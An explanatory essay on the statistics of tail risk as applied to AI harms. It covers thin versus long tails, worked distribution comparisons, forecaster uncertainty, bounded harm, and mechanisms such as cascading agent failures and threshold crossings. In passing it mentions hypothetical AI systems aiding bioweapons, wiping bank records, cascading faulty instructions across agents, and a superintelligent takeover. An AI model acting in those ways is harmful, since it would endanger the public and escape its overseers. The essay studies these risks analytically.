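# Whether the harms and benefits of advanced AI are thin-tailed or long-tailed

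## What thin and long tails are

Harm is thin-tailed when it builds up from many events of similar size, and long-tailed when most of it comes from a few very large events. The tail is the part of a probability distribution that covers rare and extreme values. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a set of review questions published with Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. Shark attacks are probably thin-tailed because a shark can seldom attack many people at once. Even the deadliest attacks therefore account for a small share of all deaths and injuries from sharks, and a guess at the number of victims in the next attack will be roughly right. Forest fires are probably long-tailed because fire spreads easily from tree to tree, so a small fire can become an enormous one. A few fires may account for most of the forest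 lost, and a guess at the size of the next fire may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Which pattern AI follows affects what counts as evidence about its safety. If AI harm resembles shark attacks, a count of ordinary incidents measures it fairly well, and preventing the common ones reduces the total. If it resembles forest fires, years of small incidents can reveal little about the total, because most of the harm lies in events that have not happened yet. Hendrycks takes the second possibility seriously. He gives the examples of an AI that helps someone develop a bioweapon and an AI that hacks a bank and wipes its financial records, and writes that one such event "could define the overall impact of an AI's deployment". He offers no data on the sizes of AI harms, so this is a hypothesis, though a reasonable one to raise. Rare events with outsize impact can also be good or mixed, and his examples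 include the internet and ChatGPT.

### The definitions

Let X be the severity of one event, measured in deaths, dollars or some other unit. The survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), gives the probability that the severity exceeds x. It falls towards zero as x grows, faster for thin tails than for long ones.

The standard of comparison is the exponential distribution, whose survival function is S(x) = e^(−μx) for some positive rate μ. Every further step of the same length cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. A distribution is thin-tailed if its survival function falls at least as fast as some exponential, and long-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, writes the condition for a long tail as a limit: e^(sx) × S(x) goes to infinity for every positive s, however small. (Statisticians, Wierman included,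 call this class "heavy-tailed" and keep "long-tailed" for a slightly smaller class inside it. Writers on AI risk rarely draw that line, and the long-tailed distributions named below fall in both classes.)

The exponential distribution is a natural border between thin and long tails because, under it, two big events are as likely as one event twice as big. For an exponential with mean 1, the chance that two independent events both exceed 50 is e^(−50) × e^(−50), or e^(−100), which is also the chance that one event exceeds 100. Under the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail, two results more than three standard deviations above the mean are nearly two thousand times as likely as one result more than six above it. With a long tail, a large total is more likely to come from a single huge event than from two events half its size.

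Four distributions cover most of what follows:

- The normal distribution is thin-tailed. Its survival function falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), faster than any exponential.
- The exponential distribution is also thin-tailed, and sits on the border.
- The lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, as tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. It is long-tailed, yet its mean and variance are always finite.
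- The Pareto distribution is long-tailed and has the form S(x) = (m/x)^α for every x above a minimum m. This is the standard example of a power-law tail, in which S(x) is proportional to x^(−α).

The exponent α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the longer the tail. Multiplying the size by ten divides the probability by 10^α, whether one starts from ten deaths or ten thousand. The variance is infinite if the index is 2 or below, and the mean is infinite too if it is 1 or below. When the mean is infinite, the average of the events seen so far never settles, because eventually a new event is large enough to raise it again.

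Nassim Taleb, who did most to popularise the subject, calls the world of thin tails Mediocristan and the world of power laws Extremistan. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives body weight as an example of the first, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, and wealth as an example of the second, since one person can be richer than the poorest two billion. It classes the normal, Poisson and exponential distributions as thin-tailed, and the Pareto and Cauchy as fat-tailed. (It also classes power laws as fat-tailed, "especially with larger exponents", but a smaller tail index, as defined here, means a fatter tail.) It puts the lognormal in neither class, which is an awkward gap because a lognormal can produce extremes as large as a Pareto's over any range of sizes that people are likely to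 observe.

### An exponential and a Pareto with the same mean

Suppose two kinds of accident each do one unit of harm on average. The severity of the first follows an exponential distribution. The severity of the second follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, so its minimum must be one third to give the same mean. The table also includes a lognormal distribution with that mean, where the logarithm of severity has a standard deviation of 2.

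| | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median event | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Chance of exceeding 1 | 37% | 19% | 16% |
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 64 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | 5 in 10⁴³⁵ | 1 in 164,000 | 1 in 237,000 |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% of events | 6% | 22% | 37% |

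Under the exponential distribution, an event a hundred times the average size almost never happens. Under the Pareto, it happens about once in 5,000 events, often enough that a safety engineer has to plan for it. Fairly large events, however, are more common under the exponential, which is more likely to exceed any threshold from about half the mean to three and a half times the mean. The Pareto's rare, huge events are balanced by many very small ones, so someone who saw only a few dozen accidents of each kind could easily conclude that the Pareto kind was milder.

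The two distributions also differ in how much more an already large event is expected to grow. Under the exponential, an accident that has passed 100 will on average end at 101, because the expected remainder is always one unit. Under the Pareto with index 1.5, it will on average end at 300, because the average size of events above any threshold is three times the threshold.

The same rule gives the shares in the table's last row. The largest 1% of exponential events are those above 4.6. They average 5.6, so they account for 5.6% of the total. The largest 1% of Pareto events are those above 7.2. They average about 21.5, so they account for about 21.5% of the total. When the tail index α is above 1, the largest fraction p of Pareto events accounts for a share p^((α−1)/α) of the total. That share rises steeply as α approaches 1, and at 1.1 the top 1% account for about 66%. Hendrycks reports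 that the top 1% of musical artists earn about 77% of all artists' revenue. If those incomes followed a Pareto distribution exactly, α would be about 1.06.

The lognormal column shows that the name of a distribution's class is an incomplete guide to how much extremes matter. This lognormal has a thinner tail than the Pareto in the mathematical sense, and the Pareto overtakes it somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Below that point, however, the lognormal produces more extreme events, and it puts more of the total into the top 1%. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the lognormal's chance of exceeding 100 drops to about 1 in 6 million and the share of the top 1% drops to 9%. So "long-tailed" covers cases in which extremes make up most of the total and cases in which they make up a moderate part of it. A claim that AI harm is long-tailed is therefore not very informative without a tail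 index, or at least a rough estimate of the share of total harm that comes from extremes.

### What it means for the largest event to dominate

Writers on long tails often say that the largest event dominates the sum. The phrase is based on a precise result, but a looser reading of it is false for most of the distributions in question.

Wierman introduces the precise result with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to a surprisingly large total, many of them are probably a little taller than usual. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million followers, and the other 49 have ordinary numbers. He calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle, because many values combine to produce the total, and the second the catastrophe principle.

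In symbols, take n independent events from the same distribution. For the long-tailed distributions in common use, as x grows with n held fixed,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n × S(x).

For large x, the right-hand side is also the chance that the largest of the n events exceeds x. The sum exceeds x whenever the largest event does, and the two probabilities are nearly equal, so when the sum exceeds x, the largest event almost always does too.

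Suppose 50 accidents happen in a year, with the harm from each drawn from the Pareto distribution in the table. The expected total is 50 units. The chance of a total above 1,000 is roughly 1 in 3,000. If that happens, the cause is almost certainly a single accident that did about 1,000 units of harm, while the other 49 together did the usual 50 or so.

Mathematicians call distributions with this property subexponential. According to *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, the class includes all the heavy-tailed distributions commonly found in applications, such as the lognormal and power laws. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that the maximum dominates the sum because a distribution is subexponential, whether or not it is a power law. If that is right, people who disagree about whether a set of disasters follows a power law or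 a lognormal can still agree that a very bad year would probably come from one very large disaster, though not on how often to expect such a year.

A long tail does not imply that the largest event equals all the others put together, although popular accounts often read it that way. The theorem describes the rare years in which the total is extraordinarily high. Among a thousand events from the Pareto with index 1.5, the largest has an expected size of about 89, against an expected total of 1,000. Among a million events, the largest comes to less than 1% of the total. Whenever the mean is finite, the largest event's share shrinks towards zero as events accumulate, although under a long tail it can shrink very slowly. The largest event keeps a substantial share, no matter how many others there are, only if the tail index is below 1. The index has to be about one half for the largest event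 to match all the rest together, in the sense that the total averages twice the largest event.

Taleb and colleagues come close to the looser reading when they write that in fat-tailed domains harm comes from the largest single event. This is right about how ruin happens, but over a long series of events, the largest one accounts for most of the total harm only when the tails are of the longest kind.

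If ten events have an expected total size of 10, the largest has an expected size of 4.2 under the Pareto distribution and 2.9 under the exponential. One event that is much larger than the other nine is therefore weak evidence of a long tail, which is part of why it is hard to estimate a tail from a short record.

### Tail events and black swans

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* defines a tail event as a rare event with a considerable impact. Hendrycks's examples include the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic, which are extreme cases of market fluctuations and disease outbreaks that otherwise attract little notice. He illustrates the effect of a tail event on averages with a set of small events whose median impact is about 3 and whose mean is about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean to about 14,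 which describes neither the small events nor the large one.

Hendrycks then draws six contrasts between thin and long tails, which he calls a caricature. Under thin tails, the whole group determines the total, no single event can be far larger than the average, and one can predict roughly how large the next will be. Under long tails, a few extremes determine the total, one event can be larger than many others combined, and prediction is much harder. These contrasts are a useful first picture, but two details need correcting. One contrast describes the typical member of a long-tailed group as "either a giant or a dwarf". In the Pareto distribution above, nearly all the members are dwarfs, and there is no gap between them and the giants. Hendrycks acknowledges that many real cases also lack such a gap.

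The other slip is that Hendrycks lists earthquake magnitude as long-tailed, when the long-tailed quantity is the energy released. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole step represents about 32 times as much energy, and no earthquake has a magnitude ten times the average. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity, measured from its minimum, follows an exponential distribution, so magnitude is thin-tailed.

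Hendrycks's working definition of a black swan is "a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people before ...". A very large earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan. Nobody knows when "the big one" will come, but Californians know they need to prepare for it. Hendrycks counts both the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as black swans, even though some people in finance foresaw the first and epidemiologists had warned governments about pandemics for years. Neither would qualify under a stricter definition that required the event to be unpredictable to everyone.

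A long tail is a matter of how large events can be, whereas an event's status as a black swan depends on what people had in mind beforehand. An AI-assisted pandemic would be a tail event whether or not anyone had predicted it, but it becomes less of a black swan as more people discuss the possibility, even if the danger stays the same. Hendrycks thinks that many AI risks known to specialists would be black swans if they occurred today, because the wider public has not heard of them, and that there may be others no one has yet imagined. His advice on when to act and how to prepare draws on both ideas, but they call for different remedies. People can build specific defences against a tail event they foresee, however rare it is, but can take only general precautions against one they have not imagined.

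### The other "long tail"

Engineers who work on self-driving cars use "long tail" in another sense, to mean the many unusual situations that a car must handle, such as a mattress on the motorway, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a horse in the wrong lane. Suppose there are ten thousand such situations and each occurs once in a hundred million miles. Each is rare, but a car will meet one of them every ten thousand miles on average. This kind of tail describes how often different situations occur and doesn't measure how much harm they cause. A car that mishandles all of them may still hurt only a few people at a time, and the severity of its crashes would then be as thin-tailed as that of shark attacks.

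Business writers use "long tail" in a related sense, for the many niche products that each sell a little, whereas a risk analyst who speaks of a long tail is worried about a few enormous events. Alexis, in *I Was Promised Long Tail Times*, recalls the hope in the early 2000s that everything would be customised to individual tastes, and complains that an age of fat tails arrived instead, with wild swings in the stock markets and other extreme events. Somebody who says that AI has a long-tail problem may mean that it is unreliable in thousands of odd situations or that it could cause a catastrophe, and a system could have either problem without the other.

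## Which quantity is supposed to have the tail

When people call AI risk long-tailed to mean that AI could cause a catastrophe, they may be referring to any of four quantities: the severity of one incident, the total harm in a year, the outcome of advanced AI's arrival, or a forecaster's beliefs about any of these. A long tail in one does not guarantee a long tail in the others, and each needs different evidence.

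### The severity of one incident

The claim about severity is true if the sizes of individual AI incidents follow a long-tailed distribution. It is the easiest of the four claims to test because incidents recur, so researchers can collect them, measure them in the same unit and see how quickly they become rarer as size increases.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, comes close to making this claim. It argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the worst losses per incident seem to be rising. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 it was a lawsuit against Google over false statements in its AI search results, which cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The proposal infers from this trend that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the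 extremes. That may be right, but the two cases are weak evidence. The record loss tends to rise under any distribution as incidents accumulate. It rises faster as firms give AI more valuable work, but even multiplying every loss by a hundred would not change the shape of the tail.

Measures of concentration have a similar limitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) calculates Gini indices from an AI incident repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Gini index is 0 when all events are the same size and approaches 1 when a single event accounts for everything. The paper finds the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. These indices are useful for deciding which harms to tackle first, but they can't establish a long tail, because the exponential distribution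 and the Pareto with index 1.5, which the previous section compared, both have a Gini index of exactly 0.5.

### The total harm in a year

A year's total loss depends on how many incidents occur and how bad each one is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) write it as a sum, Z₁ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of incidents and each Z is the loss from one incident. In the simplest version, N follows a Poisson distribution and each loss follows an exponential one, which makes the total thin-tailed. They use that version because the mathematics is easy, and they stress that nobody can specify the real loss distribution without knowing what could go wrong. They think nobody has yet imagined many of the events that could occur with frontier AI.

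The total can have a long tail if either the severity or the number of incidents does. If severity is long-tailed and the count is not, a very large total still usually comes from one huge incident, and the earlier approximation n × S(x) holds if n is the expected number of incidents. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, study the reverse case, in which the count N has the longer tail. Under certain conditions, the chance that the total exceeds x is close to the chance that N exceeds x/m, where m is the average loss. Their example is earthquake insurance, where each claim has a limit but one earthquake can produce a vast number of claims.

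An AI equivalent would be a faulty update to a popular model that costs each of three million customers $10. An insurer who counts claims would record three million losses of $10, while a regulator who counts incidents would record one loss of $30 million. The year's total is the same, but the tail is in the number of losses for the insurer and in their severity for the regulator. Anyone who makes a claim about severity therefore has to state what counts as one incident.

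Each year gives only one yearly total, so a practical test would estimate the number of incidents and their severity separately, then combine them. The shortcut of treating a bad year as one big loss is unreliable when the tail is only moderately long. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) tested the shortcut on lognormal losses and found that it performed very badly when the logarithm of the loss had a standard deviation of 1, and better when tails were longer. With a moderately long tail, a bad year may well consist of many fairly bad incidents, even though severity is formally long-tailed.

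### The outcome of advanced AI, and beliefs about it

Advanced AI will arrive only once. Calling the outcome long-tailed means claiming that many degrees of harm are possible and that their probability falls slowly as the harm grows. A good model of how failures spread could support that claim, but the outcome itself could hardly test it, because a long tail is compatible with both a harmless transition and a disastrous one. In practice, most claims about this quantity describe what somebody believes.

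A belief is long-tailed if the forecaster's own probabilities fall slowly with the size of the harm or benefit, which we can check by asking for those probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, assuming nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards. For 18 of the risks, they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Such answers give only one point on a survival function. Two experts who both give a 10% chance of more than a million deaths might differ a thousandfold on the chance of more than a billion. To describe the tail, a survey has to ask about several sizes of harm in the same unit. Scoring many forecasts against events would then test whether the forecaster's probabilities deserve trust.

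### How thin-tailed accidents produce long-tailed beliefs

A forecaster can be certain that accident severity is thin-tailed and still hold long-tailed beliefs about how severe the next accident will be. Suppose severity follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of exceeding x is e^(−μx), but the forecaster does not know the rate μ. The average severity is 1/μ, so a low rate means larger accidents on average. Suppose also that the forecaster's beliefs about μ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape k and rate b. Its density is b^k μ^(k−1) e^(−bμ) / Γ(k), where Γ is the gamma function.

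The forecaster's chance that the next accident exceeds x is the average of e^(−μx) over all the possible rates:

S(x) = ∫ e^(−μx) × b^k μ^(k−1) e^(−bμ) / Γ(k) dμ = (b / (b + x))^k.

The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+x)μ), and the integral of μ^(k−1) e^(−(b+x)μ) from zero to infinity is Γ(k)/(b + x)^k. For large x this is proportional to x^(−k), a power law with tail index k. Statisticians call this distribution a Lomax or shifted Pareto distribution, and *Parameter variability can produce heavy tails* (2025) cites work from 1968 for the result.

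With k = 2 and b = 1, the expected severity is 1 and the chance of exceeding 100 is (1/101)², or about 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who knew that the average was exactly 1 would put that chance at 4 in 10⁴⁴. The whole difference comes from the possibility that the average is much higher than 1. The forecaster who is unsure of the average gives about a 1 in 20,000 chance that it is above 100.

Choosing k = 2 assumes a forecaster who knows almost nothing. *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) treats k as an effective sample size, so this forecaster knows about as much as someone could learn from two past accidents. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) gives a formula for the tail index, 2 + 1/c², where c is the standard deviation of the forecaster's distribution for the average severity divided by that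 distribution's mean. If c is 1, the index is 3 and the chance of exceeding 100 is about 1 in 130,000. If c is one half, the index is 6 and the chance is about 1 in 86 million. An index of 2 requires c to be infinite.

Experience also shortens the tail quickly. Each accident adds 1 to k and its own size to b, and the forecast keeps the same form, as *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) notes. After ten accidents with an average severity of 1, the tail index is 12 and the chance that the next one exceeds 100 in severity is about 1 in a trillion. This estimate depends on severity being exponential and its rate staying constant. Neither is safe to assume for AI, because each generation of systems may have its own rate, and accidents with old chatbots may reveal little about new agents.

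The same formula can also describe real variation in the world. If accidents come from many kinds of system, and the rates for those kinds follow a gamma distribution, then severity across all of them follows a power law, even for someone who knows every rate. The two cases lead to different forecasts after the first huge accident. With k = 2 and b = 1, a forecaster who doesn't know the rate concludes that accidents are generally this bad after seeing one exceed 100, and expects the next to do about 101 units of harm. If each accident is instead a new draw from a known mixture, the expected size of the next one is still 1.

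The forecaster's beliefs are long-tailed whenever arbitrarily low rates cannot be ruled out, and thin-tailed if the forecaster can put a ceiling on the average severity. The power law comes from using a gamma distribution for the rate. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, argue that errors in estimating a rate, and errors in estimating those errors, multiply together to produce a lognormal distribution. They replace it with a gamma because the algebra is easier, and call the gamma a lower bound on the danger because its right-hand tail is thinner. But large losses come from rates near zero, where the gamma has more weight than the lognormal. With a lognormal rate, beliefs are still long-tailed, but every average stays finite and there is no power law.

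Taleb and Cirillo also start from a normal distribution and add 25 layers of doubt about its standard deviation. A result more than ten standard deviations above the mean becomes about 3,300 times as likely with an error of 1% at each layer, and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ times as likely with an error of 10%. (The paper pairs these figures with the wrong error rates.) The tail is still formally thin after any finite number of layers, because the standard deviation has a largest possible value. Their advice to treat the future as fatter-tailed than the past is sensible for a forecaster, but their argument is not evidence that the events themselves have changed.

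Doubt about a tail index can have an even stronger effect. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) points out that if losses follow a Pareto distribution and the forecaster gives any probability to an index of 1 or below, the expected annual loss is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman based a famous argument about climate policy on a related step. The expected number of deaths, however, cannot be infinite.

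### Harm with an upper limit

An AI accident can kill at most everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The survival function for deaths must reach zero at that point, so the mean is finite and the distribution is, strictly speaking, thin-tailed. The claim that deaths from AI are long-tailed is still meaningful if it is limited to a range. It could mean, for instance, that the survival function falls like a power law from a thousand deaths to a billion.

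Within such a range, the data can easily suggest an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way round the problem. Let Y be the harm from one event, with a minimum L and a maximum H. They convert it into a new variable with no maximum:

Z = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L)).

Far below the limit, the conversion changes almost nothing. With H at 8 billion and L negligible, 10 million deaths become 10.01 million. Closer to the limit it stretches the scale, so 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.9 billion becomes 35 billion, and 8 billion becomes infinity. Taleb and Cirillo fit a power-law tail to the large values of Z with the standard tools for extremes, then convert the fitted curve back into deaths. They call the mean of the converted curve, for events above a chosen threshold, the shadow mean because it is not visible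 in the data. The average of the recorded events is usually too low, since the rare, very large events that raise the true mean have mostly not happened yet. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) apply the method to wars and epidemics.

Suppose that accidents that kill at least 1,000 people appear to follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8. Without a limit on deaths, the mean would be infinite. With a limit of 8 billion, the shadow mean is about 106,000 deaths, while the average of a hundred recorded accidents would usually be below 20,000. Halving the limit lowers the shadow mean by only 13%, but changing the index from 0.8 to 0.7 more than triples it. The method therefore makes the mean finite but leaves most of the uncertainty, because the index is hard to estimate.

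The limit on harm also depends on the unit of measurement. Taleb and colleagues argue that harm grows without bound as destruction approaches 100%, because a whole future disappears, so destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of every event but disagree about whether harm has a limit, if one counts only present deaths and the other includes future generations. Accident records could not settle that disagreement, because it is about value.

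### Outcomes that are nearly all-or-nothing

Some AI catastrophes, such as human extinction, either happen or do not, so they have a probability but no tail index. Taleb and colleagues classify the distribution of such yes-or-no events, the Bernoulli, as thin-tailed. This is correct but unhelpful, because a single unlikely outcome can still account for all the expected harm. For example, a 1% chance that 8 billion people die gives an expected 80 million deaths.

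The same difficulty affects distributions with two peaks. If there were a 99% chance that AI kills around ten thousand people and a 1% chance that it kills everyone, nearly all the expected harm would come from the second outcome, as it might under a very long tail. But a tail index measures how slowly probability declines as harm grows, and there is no slow decline between these two peaks. A curve fitted to small accidents would not help estimate the 1% chance.

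In the short theoretical paper *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to connect the two descriptions. In the model, harm is zero until some parameter, such as computing power or autonomy, crosses a critical threshold and the system jumps to a dangerous state. The distribution of harm therefore has a lump of probability at zero plus a tail, which Perrier argues is Pareto-like. In the worked example, however, the jump grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold. If that distance follows an exponential distribution and harm is proportional to the jump, the harm is thin-tailed. A Pareto tail requires a further assumption, for instance that the parameter can overshoot the threshold by enormous amounts. The model is still a good reason to estimate the chance of crossing separately from the harm that would follow.

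*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. The decisive type is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or permanently cripples civilisation. The accumulative type is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. An accumulative risk can be thin-tailed in the severity of each disruption and still end in catastrophe. Suppose each disruption does at most two units of damage, society repairs one unit a month, and it collapses permanently if unrepaired damage reaches fifty units. No single disruption does much damage, but society still either survives or collapses for good. Adding up the damage from each disruption would miss most of the loss, which comes from the collapse.

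Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario combines slow erosion with a tail event, because the cyberattack is a large shock, although Kasirzadeh holds that a modest one could be enough once society is fragile. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh assigns no probabilities to it. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent.

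The two types differ most in what people could observe beforehand. A decisive catastrophe might follow years of minor incidents that gave no hint of it. An accumulative one should leave traces, such as slower recovery from each disruption or failures that spread further than before. Critics may doubt that anyone could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and is a reason to monitor critical thresholds. The paper leaves it to other work to locate those thresholds, and until somebody proposes a measurable one, the accumulative hypothesis can be tested only in principle.

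## What would lengthen or shorten the tail of AI harm

There is no long record of serious AI accidents, so much of the case for a long tail depends on the mechanisms by which harm could grow. Some mechanisms mathematically lead to a long tail or a sudden huge loss, whatever the technology. Four of these could apply to AI: factors that multiply together, faults that many users share, failures that cause further failures, and thresholds beyond which harm jumps. All four depend on conditions that people can change, and there are serious arguments that those conditions will mostly not hold.

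### Factors that multiply

The harm from an AI accident might equal the number of copies of a system in use, times the share that encounter the fault, times the hours before anyone stops them, times the damage each copy does in an hour. The logarithm of the harm is then the sum of the logarithms of these factors. If this sum has many independent terms and none dominates, the central limit theorem implies that it is roughly normal, so the harm is roughly lognormal.

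Suppose the harm from an AI accident depends on ten independent factors, each equally likely to be 2 or ½. Adding the factors gives an average harm of 12.5 and a maximum of 20, while multiplying them gives an average of 9.3 and a maximum of 1,024. When the factors are multiplied, the worst 1% of accidents, in which at least nine factors are 2, account for 38% of the total harm. Three factors can be enough to produce a long tail, since the product of three independent normal variables is long-tailed even though each variable is thin-tailed.

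Every real factor has a maximum, so their product has one too. A lognormal curve with the same spread as this example gives a 1 in 1,300 chance of harm above 1,024, although the true chance is zero. The lognormal approximation works well for ordinary accidents but badly for the very largest, which are the ones people disagree about.

The factors may also depend on one another. A fault that affects more copies is easier to notice, so people may stop the widest accidents soonest. If detection time falls in proportion to the number of copies affected, those two factors cancel and the tail shortens. The tail lengthens if the systems that people trust most get both the widest use and the least supervision, because high values of the factors then occur together.

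Harm can also multiply over time. Suppose it starts at 1 and grows as e^(gt) until someone stops it, and the stopping time is exponential with rate λ. Harm exceeds x if the incident lasts longer than ln(x)/g, so

S(x) = e^(−λ ln(x)/g) = x^(−λ/g).

If harm grows exponentially at rate g and people stop it at a constant average rate λ, the total harm follows a power law with tail index λ/g, even though the stopping time is thin-tailed. If harm doubles every day and people take a day on average to stop it, the index is 1.44. If they take two days, the index is 0.72 and the mean is infinite. A firm deadline removes the power law. For example, if someone always stops the incident within ten days, harm that doubles daily can grow by a factor of 1,024 at most.

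### One fault, many users

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten fail each year, and the chance that more than thirty do is about 1 in 13 million. If they all depend on one model that fails with the same probability, the average is still ten a year, but all 10,000 fail together in about one year in a thousand and none fail in the other years. Someone who watched these firms for a century would probably see no failures, and might conclude that sharing a model was much safer.

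When there are many firms, even a weak correlation between their failures greatly increases the variance of the number that fail. That variance is np(1−p)(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures. With 10,000 firms, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 100 times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

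A single shared model produces either no failures or 10,000, another all-or-nothing outcome that has no tail index. Such a failure would be a dragon king, an event too large to fit the curve drawn from the smaller incidents before it. Shared failure produces a long tail in the strict sense if the groups of users sharing a provider vary enormously in size, because the sizes of failures then follow the sizes of the groups.

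Each failure can also do more harm when many happen at once. A hospital whose software fails can send patients to the next hospital, unless the same software has failed there too. This is one reason shared failures worry insurers.

Firms that use the same model will not always fail together, because their data, permissions and human checks differ. A provider that releases each update to 1% of its customers first will catch many faults before they reach the rest. A large provider may also be safer than the many small ones it replaces. If its specialists cut the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000, the average falls from ten failures a year to one, but the worst year is as bad as before. Concentration can therefore reduce average harm while increasing the share of the remaining harm that comes from extreme events.

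### Failures that cause further failures

An AI agent that has gone wrong may send faulty instructions to other agents, some of which follow them and pass them on. Mathematicians call this kind of spread a branching process. If each failure directly causes an average of R further failures, and R is below 1, the expected total number of failures is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R). The table assumes that the number of failures each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution.

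| R | Expected size | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 in 10⁸⁸ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 in 40 |

At R = 1, the probability of an outbreak larger than x falls as x^(−1/2), so the tail index is one half. When R is just below 1, the probability follows nearly the same curve up to a size of roughly 2/(1−R)², then falls exponentially. That size is about 200 when R is 0.9 and about 20,000 when R is 0.99. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average outbreak ten times as large, but an outbreak larger than 1,000 about 1,700 times as likely.

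When R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out while it is still small or keeps going until it starts to run out of systems to affect. With R at 1.1, about 82% of outbreaks die out early and the other 18% keep going.

The exponential cut-off below R = 1 keeps the tail thin only if two further conditions hold. First, no single failure can directly trigger a vast number of others. If one can, as might happen on a platform that runs millions of agents, outbreak sizes also have a long tail, however low R is on average. Second, R must stay well below 1. If R varies between incidents, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that an outbreak exceeds size x falls as 1/x and the expected size is infinite, even though every outbreak ends.

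R also changes during a real outbreak, as defenders notice the problem, disconnect systems and fix the fault, and as fewer vulnerable targets remain. A fast outbreak may be over before any of this helps.

### Thresholds

The theorem at the centre of Perrier's paper on threshold crossings is meant to link the chance of crossing a critical point to the tail of the harm that follows. Write a for the parameter, c for its critical value and Y for the harm, which is zero when a is below c. The theorem assumes that for large y there is an offset η(y), never negative and shrinking to zero as y grows, such that

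P(Y > y) = P(a ≥ c + η(y)).

Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of extreme harm in effect means limiting the chance of crossing the threshold. Under the theorem, if the system's jump grows as a power of the distance past the threshold, the tail of harm is "asymptotically Pareto-like".

The equation cannot hold as written. As y grows, the offset shrinks and the right-hand side rises towards the probability of crossing, but the left-hand side is a survival function, so it must fall towards zero. The error comes from combining two cases that behave in opposite ways.

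In one case, harm grows without limit as the parameter gets closer to the threshold. Suppose it equals K/(a − c)^m just above c. Harm then exceeds y when a lies between c and c + (K/y)^(1/m), so the inequality points the other way. If f is the probability density of a, then for large y

P(Y > y) ≈ f(c) × (K/y)^(1/m).

Suppose harm grows as 1/dᵐ, where d is a parameter's distance from a threshold. If the parameter varies randomly and its density is continuous and positive at the threshold, harm has a power-law tail with index 1/m. A normally distributed parameter is enough. In a branching process, for example, each event triggers R more on average, and the expected total size is 1/(1−R), which grows without limit as R approaches 1 from below. Here m = 1, so if R varies between incidents and its density stays positive as R approaches 1, the expected size has a tail index of 1.

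The paper's worked example is the other case, in which harm grows as a square root. The system settles at the low point of an energy curve, V(x) = x³ − ax, which is at x = √(a/3). Harm above y requires a distance proportional to y², so the offset grows with y, although the theorem requires it to vanish. The square root shortens whatever tail a has. If a is normal, the survival function of harm falls roughly as e^(−ky⁴) for some constant k, faster than a normal distribution's. If a follows a Pareto distribution with index α, harm has an index of 2α.

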